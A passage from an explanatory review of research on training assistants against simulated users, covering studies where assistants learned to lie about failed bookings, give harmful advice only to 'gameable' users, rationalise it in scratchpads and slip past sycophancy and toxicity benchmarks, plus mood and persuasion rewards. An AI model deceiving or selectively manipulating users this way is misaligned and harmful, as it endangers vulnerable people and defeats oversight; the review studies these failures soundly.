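The method is also crude. Each opening situation produced only one conversation, so the labels compare replies to different users, and a good label may partly mean that the user was easy to please. The algorithm also finds better strategies only through random variation in what the assistant writes. Williams and colleagues used it as a placeholder for stronger methods. In early tests, they also tried a variant of expert iteration, which trains the assistant to imitate only the best conversations, and got similar results more slowly and less reliably.

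### Four kinds of conversation

| Environment | Replies | Situation | What the user rates highly | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | The user is tempted by a harmful habit | Approval of the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Replies that don't mention an error | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 2 | The user is unsure whether to do something risky | Replies that suit their mood, which is good after the risky act | 8.35 | 9.50 |
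| Political-questions | 1 | The user asks for an opinion on a political topic | Agreement with their ideology | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The ratings in the table measure what the training rewarded, not harm. To measure harm, Williams and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini as a judge and counted the conversations it scored above the midpoint of its scale. In action-advice, they instead counted how often the user did the risky thing.

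In therapy-talk, the researchers wrote the preference for bad advice into the rater's instructions. For example, they wrote that a user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people reward such advice. It does show that the assistant, which at first behaved almost entirely well in this environment, learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained assistant called it a great idea.

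The speed surprised the researchers, because the best-rated replies went against the model's safety training and the algorithm could learn only from random variation in the model's replies. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up how subtle differences between acceptable replies affect the reward. A slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly higher rating, so the next version of the assistant is more indulgent on average. Its random variation then includes replies that the original model would almost never have written.

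The Political-questions environment worked similarly. The users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and their wording revealed their views. The assistant already tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views. When a user asked whether political change sometimes requires violence, the trained assistant said yes and praised Stalin's record.

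In booking-assistance, the assistant's instructions included the fact that users can't see error messages, and the rater's included the line "The user doesn't like errors." The assistant learned to avoid mentioning errors by claiming the booking had gone through, raising doubts about whether the user should book at all, or asking for more details as though nothing had happened.

The booking tool fails in every conversation, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If the tool usually worked, "your table is booked" would usually be true, and the assistant would have far fewer chances to learn to lie. The conversation also ends before the user arrives at the restaurant and finds no table. A simulated user who came back angry would lower the reward for lying, but real users who rate a conversation as soon as it ends don't know about the missing table either.

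Therapy-talk and political-questions have only one reply per conversation, so they show feedback gaming but no delayed gain from changing the user. In booking-assistance, much of the reward for a lie comes immediately. Action-advice is the only environment where something the user does after the first reply affects a later rating.

### Action-advice, step by step

1. The user describes a risky act and their doubts about it. The eight topics include gambling, smoking and neglecting medication. In one conversation, a transplant patient wants to skip a dose of the drug that stops the body from rejecting the new organ, because the side effects are unpleasant, and asks whether it is safe to miss just one.
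2. The assistant replies and the rater gives the first rating. The rater's instructions describe the user as emotional and likely to rate replies by how they feel.
3. GPT-4o-mini, now acting as a *transition model*, reads the conversation and estimates on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely the user is to go ahead. The program converts the estimate into a probability and draws the outcome at random.
4. The program writes the outcome into the conversation. A new instruction informs the simulator what the user decided and how the experience felt, and the simulator writes the user's next message to match. The risky act turns out to be a good experience. The transplant patient reports skipping the medication and feeling free.
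5. The assistant replies again and the rater gives the second rating. The average of the two ratings decides whether the conversation counts as good, bad or neither, and both replies get the same label.

The paper gives the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, for the conversion in step 3. Applied directly to a score between 1 and 5, it would never give a probability below 73%, so the program presumably rescales the score first.

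These steps contain all the parts of the wavering user's case. The transition model determines how much a reply raises the chance that the user acts, and the good experience in step 4 raises the next rating. During training, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of the risky act, and a much larger share of users went ahead. The assistant encouraged the transplant patient to trust their gut and said that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference. When the patient reported skipping the dose, the assistant celebrated with them.

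Even here, it is hard to know how much of the learning came from changing the user. The mean rating rose from 8.35 to 9.50, but that mean covers both replies. An emotional user may immediately prefer a permissive answer, and turn-by-turn training would reward that too. To isolate the effect of the later reward from a changed user, a researcher could train another assistant with the same simulator, credit each reply only with its own rating, and compare how many users go ahead. If just as many did, the later reward would have contributed little.

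One objection is that the risky act always turns out well. In response, Williams and colleagues suggest that an assistant could learn which users are likely to enjoy the act in the short term and encourage only those users. They add that this would depend heavily on how predictable such experiences are and on what the assistant knows about the user. They didn't test this selection in action-advice, but they tested a similar kind in therapy-talk.

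### Learning which users to target

In the runs described so far, every simulated user was a *gameable user*, meaning one who can be led to rate harmful behaviour highly. The researchers considered it least plausible that all users would be gameable in therapy-talk, since many people who seek help would value a difficult truth more than approval. They therefore mixed gameable users, who wanted the assistant to approve of the harmful habit, with users who wanted it to advise against the habit.

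The assistant also received a short file about each user, like the notes that some chatbots keep between conversations. The files on gameable users listed traits such as believing that the chatbot is never wrong, while the other files described people who make their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give those users harmful advice while continuing to treat the others well. In one example, two nearly identical files describe a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The assistant praised the independent Mateo for recognising the harm and helped him look for the causes of his anger, but it blamed the gameable Mateo's staff and family and advised him to shout more.

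The ratings show why an assistant would learn to treat the two groups differently:

| Assistant | Mean rating from gameable users | Mean rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

An assistant that encouraged everybody would please gameable users but lose nearly all approval from the rest. The first two rows imply that, if it couldn't tell the two groups apart, this would increase its average reward only when more than about 55% of users were gameable. An assistant that can recognise gameable users can encourage only them and keep the others' approval.

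The table also suggests that a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would think the training had succeeded. In a population with 2% gameable users, training raises the mean from 6.74 to 7.13, and about nine tenths of the increase comes from users whom the assistant treats well.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a forum post about the work, reports almost no difference in harm to gameable users when their share of the population changed. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users did please them less than the one trained only on them, with a rating of 6.50 compared with 8.61. The post argues that the number of gameable conversations in the training data probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a tiny part of its training text. If so, a widely used product could provide enough examples even if very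 few of its users were gameable. For example, if only one in a thousand were gameable, a million users would include a thousand of them.

### Can it find them without a label?

Describing a user as gullible comes close to telling the assistant whom to target. Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which they removed this description and made half of the users gameable.

In one version, the files differed only in the users' favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, so a file might mention a red stethoscope cover or a blue stress ball. The assistant learned to give harmful advice to the users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the files described gameable users as gullible. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so that it tried fewer harmful replies. The word also didn't fit how the simulated users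 rated replies, since they rewarded only approval of what they already wanted to do.

In versions with no file, the assistant again learned quickly when the users' opening messages differed noticeably. When the differences were subtle, it struggled with only one reply but did better with two, because it could see how the user reacted to the first.

In the hardest version, the opening messages were identical, and the assistant had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. The assistant can learn to target people without any prior information about them, but it makes many mistakes.

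This limits what we can conclude from the 2% result. In that test, users' files clearly showed which kind of user they were, while the versions with weaker clues had equal numbers of both kinds. As Williams and colleagues note, an assistant that is unsure about a user has to consider how common gameable users are. If only 2% of users were gameable and the clues were weak, most of the users it took for gameable could be ordinary users, who rate harmful advice badly. The assistant might then get better ratings by giving everyone good advice.

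Where the clues are clear, the result resembles a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers usually study backdoors planted by an attacker, but here the behaviour came from ordinary training on ratings, and the trigger was a description of the user. The researchers point out that people could also, deliberately or by accident, train a model through their own feedback to behave harmfully only towards someone with their profile.

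### What standard tests picked up

Developers normally test a model on benchmarks before release. Williams and colleagues used two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. In the first test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about the user's opinion, and the score is how much the hint changes its accuracy. In the second, the model comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, and the score is how much more positive or negative the comments become when the user says, for example, that they like the work. In the third, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

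| Assistant | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests detected changes in two cases. The toxicity score was 50% higher after training on therapy-talk with only gameable users, and the first sycophancy score was more than 60% higher after training on political-questions. A developer who compared scores from before and after training might investigate. But the scores barely reflected how extreme the behaviour had become. The assistant that learned to lie about bookings scored the same as before on all three tests, and the one that talked people into risky acts scored as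 less sycophantic than the original model.

The assistant trained with 2% gameable users also looked slightly better than the original, which makes sense because the benchmark questions don't include the character traits that trigger its harmful behaviour. One of the researchers guessed, in the discussion below their post, that adding those traits would make the scores much worse. But a developer would have to know which traits to add, and the favourite colours show that the traits could be arbitrary.

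Some of the behaviour carried over to other environments, so narrow tricks specific to each environment don't fully explain why the benchmarks missed the problem. The assistant trained on action-advice, which had never practised bookings, consistently lied about them, and simulated booking users rated it 7.68, up from 2.91 for the original model. Training on therapy-talk with gameable users raised the rating on political questions to 9.56, almost as high as training on those questions directly. But training on booking-assistance didn't transfer to therapy-talk, where the rating from gameable users fell from 4.30 to 3.87.

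An LLM judge that reads conversations like those used in training can recognise the open encouragement in therapy-talk, but it often misses the subtler steering in bookings and advice. An outside evaluator may not have access to such conversations. Judges also miss some overt cases. GPT-4o-mini didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it also had evidence that the user was gullible, so some of the measured rates of harm are probably too low.

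### What the assistant wrote when asked to reason first

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may read it to see why a model behaves as it does. Williams and colleagues took an assistant trained on therapy-talk with 10% gameable users and asked it to plan each reply in a private scratchpad, which it had not done during training.

The assistant's reasoning almost never led it to reconsider its harmful advice, and usually justified the advice as good for the user. In one test, a gameable user who had never taken methamphetamine asked whether he should. According to his file, thousands of doctors were certain he would die in great pain if he took it. The assistant usually recommended the drug anyway. In one scratchpad it wrote, "The doctors are wrong, and I am right." In another, it reversed the facts and wrote that he would die without the drug. The assistant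 advised against taking it in one of 20 attempts, which was the only time the researchers saw the reasoning prevent harmful advice.

They call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. The assistants rarely wrote openly in their scratchpads about exploiting the user's weaknesses, so a monitor that searched only for stated bad intentions would miss most of the harmful replies.

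These texts are uncertain evidence of why the assistant acted as it did. Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Their instructions also asked the model repeatedly why it had each goal, because milder instructions produced only vague explanations. A model pressed this way may invent a motive. The comparison between matched users is stronger evidence, because it depends only on what the assistant does. The assistant switched between good and harmful advice when only the user's character traits changed. Yet when the researchers asked it whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no.

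### Other models, longer conversations and real people

Harmful behaviour also increased significantly when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2, an open model from Google, in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). The researchers had tuned the training settings less carefully for these models, so they regard the results as a lower limit.

All of these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Newer assistants may have safety training that is harder to undo, but they may also be better at recognising which users are gameable. These experiments can't show which matters more.

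They also provide little evidence about long conversations, because training was unstable in the runs with up to ten turns. The researchers expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible. But the harmful behaviour they demonstrated comes from conversations with one or two replies, so they have not shown that a model learns to build up a user's trust or dependence over many turns.

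The study involved no real users. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying the assistant and collecting ratings would have been very costly, and that letting it give people this kind of advice could raise ethical problems. Their main reply to doubts about realism is that the simulated users don't need to be typical. If an assistant can learn to target 2% of users, it could learn to give harmful replies even if only a small minority of real people rate them highly.

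They give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people reward agreement with their own views. Others rate the assistant before the bad consequences appear, or can't see what it did, as with the failed bookings. A few may deliberately reward harmful behaviour to change the model.

This reply convincingly answers the objection that most people would give bad advice a bad rating, but it is less convincing about how the minority would behave. The simulated gameable users consistently rewarded one thing, and their files identified them clearly. A real person with a gambling problem might welcome encouragement one evening and resent it the next morning, or might never rate the conversation. The assistant would then need more conversations to learn whom to target, though a large company might well have enough.

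## What happens when the reward is the simulated user's mood or belief?

Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, so their assistants gained from influencing users only where it raised the ratings. Other researchers reward the change in the user directly. They train an assistant to improve a simulated user's mood, or to move the user towards a particular belief, and compute the reward from the user's simulated state. This rewards influence by design, as UserRL's persuasion task did. Such experiments can still show how readily an assistant learns to influence a simulated user, which methods it learns, and whether they work on simulators it wasn't trained with.

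### A mood score as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a small model to comfort people. They started from the observation that assistants do well at mathematics and code but often respond badly to distress. Developers had mostly tried to fix this by having models imitate counselling conversations, which are scarce. An assistant that practised on an emotionally responsive simulated user might discover what helps.

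The user in this training is the Sentient Agent, a simulator that many of the same researchers first built to evaluate models. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. To create a persona, a language model receives three sentences of everyday conversation and a few personality traits, and invents a person who fits them. It then writes a story about what is troubling this person, including which kinds of reply would raise their mood and which would lower it. The 500 training users have eight hidden intentions between them:

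| What the user secretly wants | Training users |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance in reflecting on their own part and growing from it | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 |
| Somebody who listens attentively | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps with the difficulty | 58 |
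| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

The assistant doesn't see the intention. Its instructions describe the user as a friend and tell it to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. After each reply, the simulator works out what the assistant was trying to express, whether this fits the hidden intention, and how the user feels about it. It then gives a change in mood between −10 and +10, which the program adds to a running score from 0 to 100.

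The simulator then writes the user's next message to match the new score. The user may hint at the hidden intention but must not state it. A user who reaches 100 thanks the assistant and says goodbye, while one whose mood gets very low ends the conversation. Otherwise, the conversation continues for at most ten turns.

The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100. If $e_0$ is the mood at the start and $\Delta_t$ is the change after reply $t$, then, as long as the score stays between its limits,

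$$r = \frac{e_T}{100} = \frac{e_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T}{100}$$

Suppose a user's mood starts at 40 and four replies change it by +8, −3, +10 and +10. The final score is 65 and the reward is 0.65. The assistant has no control over the starting mood, so it can increase its reward only by changing the user's mood. A reply that lowers the mood by 3 points still increases the final reward if it causes later replies to raise the mood by more than 3 extra points. An uncomfortable but useful question could have this effect, and so could making a user anxious in order to reassure them.

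### What the assistant learned

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with PPO or GRPO. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply. The table gives the simulated user's average final mood in 100 new emotional-support scenarios (the Sentient Benchmark) and in everyday chit-chat, which was not part of the training.

| Assistant | Emotional support | Chit-chat |
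|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO without reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| OpenAI o3, no extra training | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 82.4 | 83.3 |

Before training, the simulated user's mood ended below 10 in 76% of the emotional-support conversations, compared with 9% for the best version. That version's score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, so it lost little general ability.

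The improvement is better evidence that the optimisation worked than that the assistant would comfort people well. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, played the user in both training and evaluation, and the test users had the same eight hidden intentions as the training users. Chit-chat, which the assistant had not practised, is a slightly more independent test, although DeepSeek-V3 played the user there too. The best version gained 65.9 points on emotional support and 24.3 on chit-chat. It scored 16.5 points higher than o3 on emotional support but 20.9 points lower on chit-chat, so much of what it learned seems specific to the training setting.

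Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the assistant learned real empathy. They cite earlier evidence that the simulator's mood score correlates strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. An LLM judge also rated the trained versions higher on five skills, including insight into the user's situation and guiding a conversation.

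They then tracked what the replies contained. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, with deep empathy increasing more than eightfold in the best version. Both tended to lower the user's mood at the start of training and raised it by the end. Advice stayed rare, but replies containing it went from lowering the mood by about 4 points on average early in training to raising it later. This is some of the better evidence for their view, because it suggests that the assistant learned when advice is welcome instead of abandoning it.

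The same figures fit a less favourable reading, in which the assistant learned to praise and agree because this raises the score. The deep empathy category includes telling the user that one shares their view, as well as telling a story from one's own life. In one of the researchers' examples, a supporter remembers crying secretly under the quilt in the last year of high school. A language model has no such memory, so this reply would be a lie, but it would count as deep empathy in the analysis and could earn a higher reward. The LLM judge's scores can't show which reading is right, because none of its five scales measures whether the user's account was fair or the praise deserved.

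Wang and colleagues checked for one form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what the designer wanted. They found that the increase in mood didn't simply come from longer replies. This doesn't rule out flattery, which doesn't require a longer reply.

### What a "verifiable" emotion score verifies

The word "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and code, where nothing the assistant writes can change the answer key. Wang and colleagues call their mood score verifiable because each change in it follows a fixed series of reasoning steps, based on the persona, the goal and the conversation so far. They also call the score deterministic and contrast it with a learned reward model, which outputs a number without an explanation.

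Written reasoning is an advantage because researchers can read why the mood rose or fell. But a language model still generates the mood score, based partly on the assistant's replies. The procedure specifies how the score is produced but doesn't establish whether the user is better off.

Suppose a simulated user has shouted at a colleague over a mistake that was his own, and his hidden intention is to hear that he did nothing wrong. Agreeing with him raises his mood by 8, while gently pointing out the mistake lowers it by 5. Anyone can check from the simulator's reasoning that both numbers follow from its instructions, yet pointing out the mistake would probably do him more good. The simulator is told to consider what the reply expresses, whether it fits the user's wishes and how the user feels, but not whether the reply is true or how the user will fare the next day.

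Only 66 of the 500 training users want to hear that they are blameless, and some of them may well be right. Another 132 want a critical analysis or help with examining their own part, and automatic agreement would not please them. Wang and colleagues argue that this variety reduces reward hacking, and it does stop an assistant from pleasing everyone with a single habit. But it also rewards an assistant for working out which users want agreement and giving it to them. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained told users apart in a similar way, and gave harmful advice only to the gameable ones.

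A developer could separate the two readings with pairs of scenarios. In each pair, both users would want to hear that they are not at fault, but only one would be blameless. If the trained assistant reassured both equally, it would be following the users' wishes and ignoring the facts. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a separate limit on emotional harm that the assistant must respect while it pursues engagement, but they report no experiments.

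### Practising on a harder user

The designers of a simulated user choose how easily it cheers up. Wang and colleagues built a second version of their user that is more demanding and more reserved. Given the same conversations and replies, the original user's mood rose 52.4% of the time and the harder user's mood rose 33.1% of the time. The researchers then trained assistants with each version and tested them on both.

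| Tested with | Assistant | Trained with original user | Trained with harder user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | With reasoning | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| Original user | Without reasoning | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Harder user | With reasoning | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| Harder user | Without reasoning | 47.7 | 25.9 |

Training with the harder user produced worse assistants, even in tests with the harder user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak assistant too little feedback. If almost every conversation goes badly, the algorithm has few successes to learn from. The assistant that reasoned before replying got better at inferring unspoken needs from the harder user, but its suggestions for solving problems got worse, probably because few conversations reached that stage.

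According to Wang and colleagues, the original simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal, while the harder user requires the assistant to address the goal explicitly. A developer who picks the simulator that gives the best benchmark scores would therefore pick the user who is easier to please.

The skills the assistant learned with the original user still helped when the user was harder to please, which suggests it had not learned only to please undemanding users. But the best assistant's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 with the harder user, so almost 20 points depended on the user's disposition.

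### Mood when the user also has a task

RLVER measures success only by the user's mood. In conversations about bookings, a program can also check whether the user got what they asked for. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant called LUSTER on such conversations, with rewards for mood alone, task success alone, and both together.

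For the mood reward, the assistant writes several candidate replies to the same message. The simulator estimates how the user would feel after each one, and the program scores a positive emotion as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. Each reply's reward is the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below the candidates' average. This trains on mood turn by turn, because a reply gets credit only for the user's next emotion. The success reward is instead an estimate of how the reply affects the outcome of the whole conversation.

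Feng and colleagues ran the comparison with two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The mood column gives the average over the conversation, from −1 to +1. An error is a piece of information that the assistant had planned to convey but left out of its reply, or one it invented that was not in the plan.

| Model | Reward | Task success | Mood | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (imitation only) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
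| Llama | Mood | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Llama | Success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Llama | Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |
| Phi | None (imitation only) | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Phi | Mood | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Phi | Success | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Phi | Both | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

With Llama, the mood reward produced the happiest users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues explain that a reply can please the simulated user even when it contains invented or incomplete information. With Phi, the same reward slightly increased task success, so Llama's drop in task completion isn't a general result. The more consistent problem was an increase in errors, which occurred with both models. Adding the success reward gave the highest task success in both cases, but mood improved less.

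### Belief as the reward

An assistant can also earn its reward by changing what the user thinks. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its experiments on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The theory describes how far a sender can influence a fully rational receiver just by choosing what information to reveal.

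Suppose 20% of a dealer's used cars are sound, and buyers will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. No cars sell if the dealer reveals nothing, and 20% sell if the dealer reveals the condition of every car. The dealer can instead commission an inspection that all the sound cars and a quarter of the unsound ones pass. Sound cars that pass and unsound cars that pass each make up 20% of the total, so a car that has passed is exactly 50% likely to be sound, and 40% of the cars sell. The buyers know how the inspection works and draw the correct conclusion, yet the dealer sells twice as many cars as with full disclosure.

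In general, the sender chooses a probability distribution $\tau$ over the beliefs $\mu$ that the receiver may end up with:

$$\max_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \tau}[\hat v(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \tau}[\mu] = \mu_0$$

Here $\hat v(\mu)$ is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$, and $\mu_0$ is the receiver's initial belief. The constraint requires a rational receiver's beliefs to average to $\mu_0$. In the example, the buyer ends up at 50% for two fifths of the cars and at 0% for the rest, which averages to 20%.

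Cheng and You replaced both parties with language models, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the sender and a fixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the receiver. The sender argued for claims from collections of online debates and other persuasion data. After reading its message, the receiver chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The sender's reward was how far the receiver had moved towards support. After training, Cheng and You tested the sender on the same receiver and on two models it had not been trained against. The table shows the average movement before and after training with PPO.

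| Receiver | One message, before | One message, after | Three rounds, before | Three rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The sender got better at moving all three receivers, and it improved most with Mistral, which it had not trained on. Cheng and You conclude that the sender didn't learn only to exploit one receiver's architecture. The evidence supports this, but the effects are modest. Over three rounds, training added 0.17 of a step with the Llama receiver and only 0.06 with Qwen. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the Llama receiver by 1.27 steps without this training.

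In these results, the choice of receiver matters more than whether the sender was trained. The untrained sender moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained one moved Llama. Mistral's movement is also hard to reconcile with the theory. A rational receiver who expects one-sided arguments should move towards some claims and away from others, apart from the effect of rounding a belief to seven positions. Mistral moved by more than a full step on average towards whatever the sender argued for. Cheng and You had 45 people check the receiver's changes of position. They found the changes broadly reasonable in direction and size, but they checked only transcripts with Llama, the hardest of the three receivers to persuade.

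The theory assumes that the sender's information is accurate and that the receiver knows how the sender selected it, so Cheng and You describe their framework as truthful persuasion that improves welfare. The training reward doesn't enforce either condition. It depends only on the position the receiver chooses, so a false argument gets the same reward as a true one if the receiver believes it. In a separate analysis, Cheng and You found that the models relied most on evidence, credibility and the impact of a proposal. These categories describe the style of an argument, and invented evidence would be classified the same way as real evidence.

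### Measuring belief after every turn

A reward at the end of a conversation gives little information about which reply led to it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues therefore measure the simulated user's belief after every turn and reward each change.

In their scenarios, both sides have secrets. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol he helped develop. He hides his fear that a change would reopen an internal review of two complications, and she hides that the hospital could lose its status as a top-level trauma centre if he refuses. The simulator's instructions also specify how each simulated user resists. Some need evidence, some need to save face, some resist any pressure, and others can't make up their minds.

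After each turn, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the simulator three yes-or-no questions in that copy. They concern whether the persuader understands the user's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the user has become more open to the proposal. The program doesn't wait for a written explanation. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, then deletes the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation. For each question $k$ at turn $t$, the score is $s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}$, which lies between −1 and +1. The average of the three scores is the belief $B_t$, and the reward for the turn is

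$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

In one test conversation, a lab manager wants a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. On the third turn, she proposes a concrete 30-day plan, and his three scores change from −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96 to +0.99, −0.64 and +1.00. The average rises from −0.98 to +0.45, which gives a reward of about 0.72. On the fourth turn, she leaves the terms to him, and the remaining negative score rises to +0.91. He agrees on the fifth. Leaving him the choice may have been considerate, but it was also an effective way to get a particular decision, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

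Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the final belief and the first, because the intermediate beliefs cancel. As with the RLVER score, the assistant can earn this reward only by changing the user. Liu and colleagues combined it with a reward for the final decision (+3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection) and with an LLM judge's rating of the persuader's strategy. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against Qwen3-14B as the simulated user, and tested it on 120 new scenarios.

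| Training reward | Accepted | Accepted with a condition | No decision | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Decision and judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Full acceptance rose from 5.0% to 52.5%, and most of the increase came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Acceptance rose partly because GRPO gets no training signal from the outcome when all the conversations in a group end the same way, which happened in 21% of groups in training without the belief reward. The user's measured belief usually still differs between such conversations. Developers thus have a practical reason to reward changes in the user's state even when their goal is something else.

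The belief reward worked badly on its own, and doubling its weight in the combination reduced full acceptance to 30.0%. To find out why, Liu and colleagues classified 5,108 of the persuaders' messages. Explaining in detail who would do what, and when, increased acceptance the most but earned the least belief reward. Open questions about the user's concerns earned the most belief reward but had no significant effect on acceptance. An assistant can therefore make a simulated user feel understood without bringing them closer to a decision. This also matters for emotional support, because the reward there measures only how the user feels.

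Nothing in the reward directly penalises pressure or deception. A yes to any of the three belief questions counts in the persuader's favour. The judge rates whether the persuader asks about concerns, fits its approach to the user and changes course after resistance, but not whether it is honest. Liu and colleagues note that a question about feeling pressured could count against the persuader, but they didn't use one in these experiments. They also acknowledge that their check for reward hacking can detect only problems covered by the judge's criteria.

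### Does the influence carry over to other models?

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained persuader on two simulated users that it hadn't encountered in training, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. For comparison, they ran three other models on the same 60 scenarios with the same instructions but no special training. The table shows the rate of full acceptance by simulated user (rows) and persuader (columns).

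| Simulated user | Trained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Qwen3-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% |

The small trained model did better than all three with every simulated user. With one conversation per scenario, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, but most of the trained model's leads are larger than that. The comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen3-4B, so it doesn't show how much of the success with the new users came from training. Most of it probably did, since the untrained model scored only 5.0% in the main test.

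This transfer is also limited because the three simulated users, though different models, all followed the same written procedure for when to accept, reject or end a stalled conversation. The persuader's instructions described the possible decisions and advised it how to respond to them. The trained model may therefore have learned to satisfy this procedure, in addition to anything it learned about persuasion. Cheng and You's receivers had no procedure this elaborate, and the transfer in that study was smaller.

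The two experiments show that a small model can learn to influence a simulated user, and that some of what it learns also works on models it didn't practise on. It may have learned arguments and ways of listening that would work on almost anyone, or ways to exploit weaknesses that language models share, such as a tendency to agree with detailed, confident proposals. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations, because language models played all the users.

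## How do gullible or over-cooperative simulators distort the results?

The results of these training experiments depend on how closely simulated users behave like people. One possible error is *simulator gullibility*, a simulator's tendency to believe, agree or be pleased more easily than a real person would. Comparisons with people have found this error, but also simulated users who are harder to persuade than people or are persuaded by different arguments.

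### Simulated customers make the job easier

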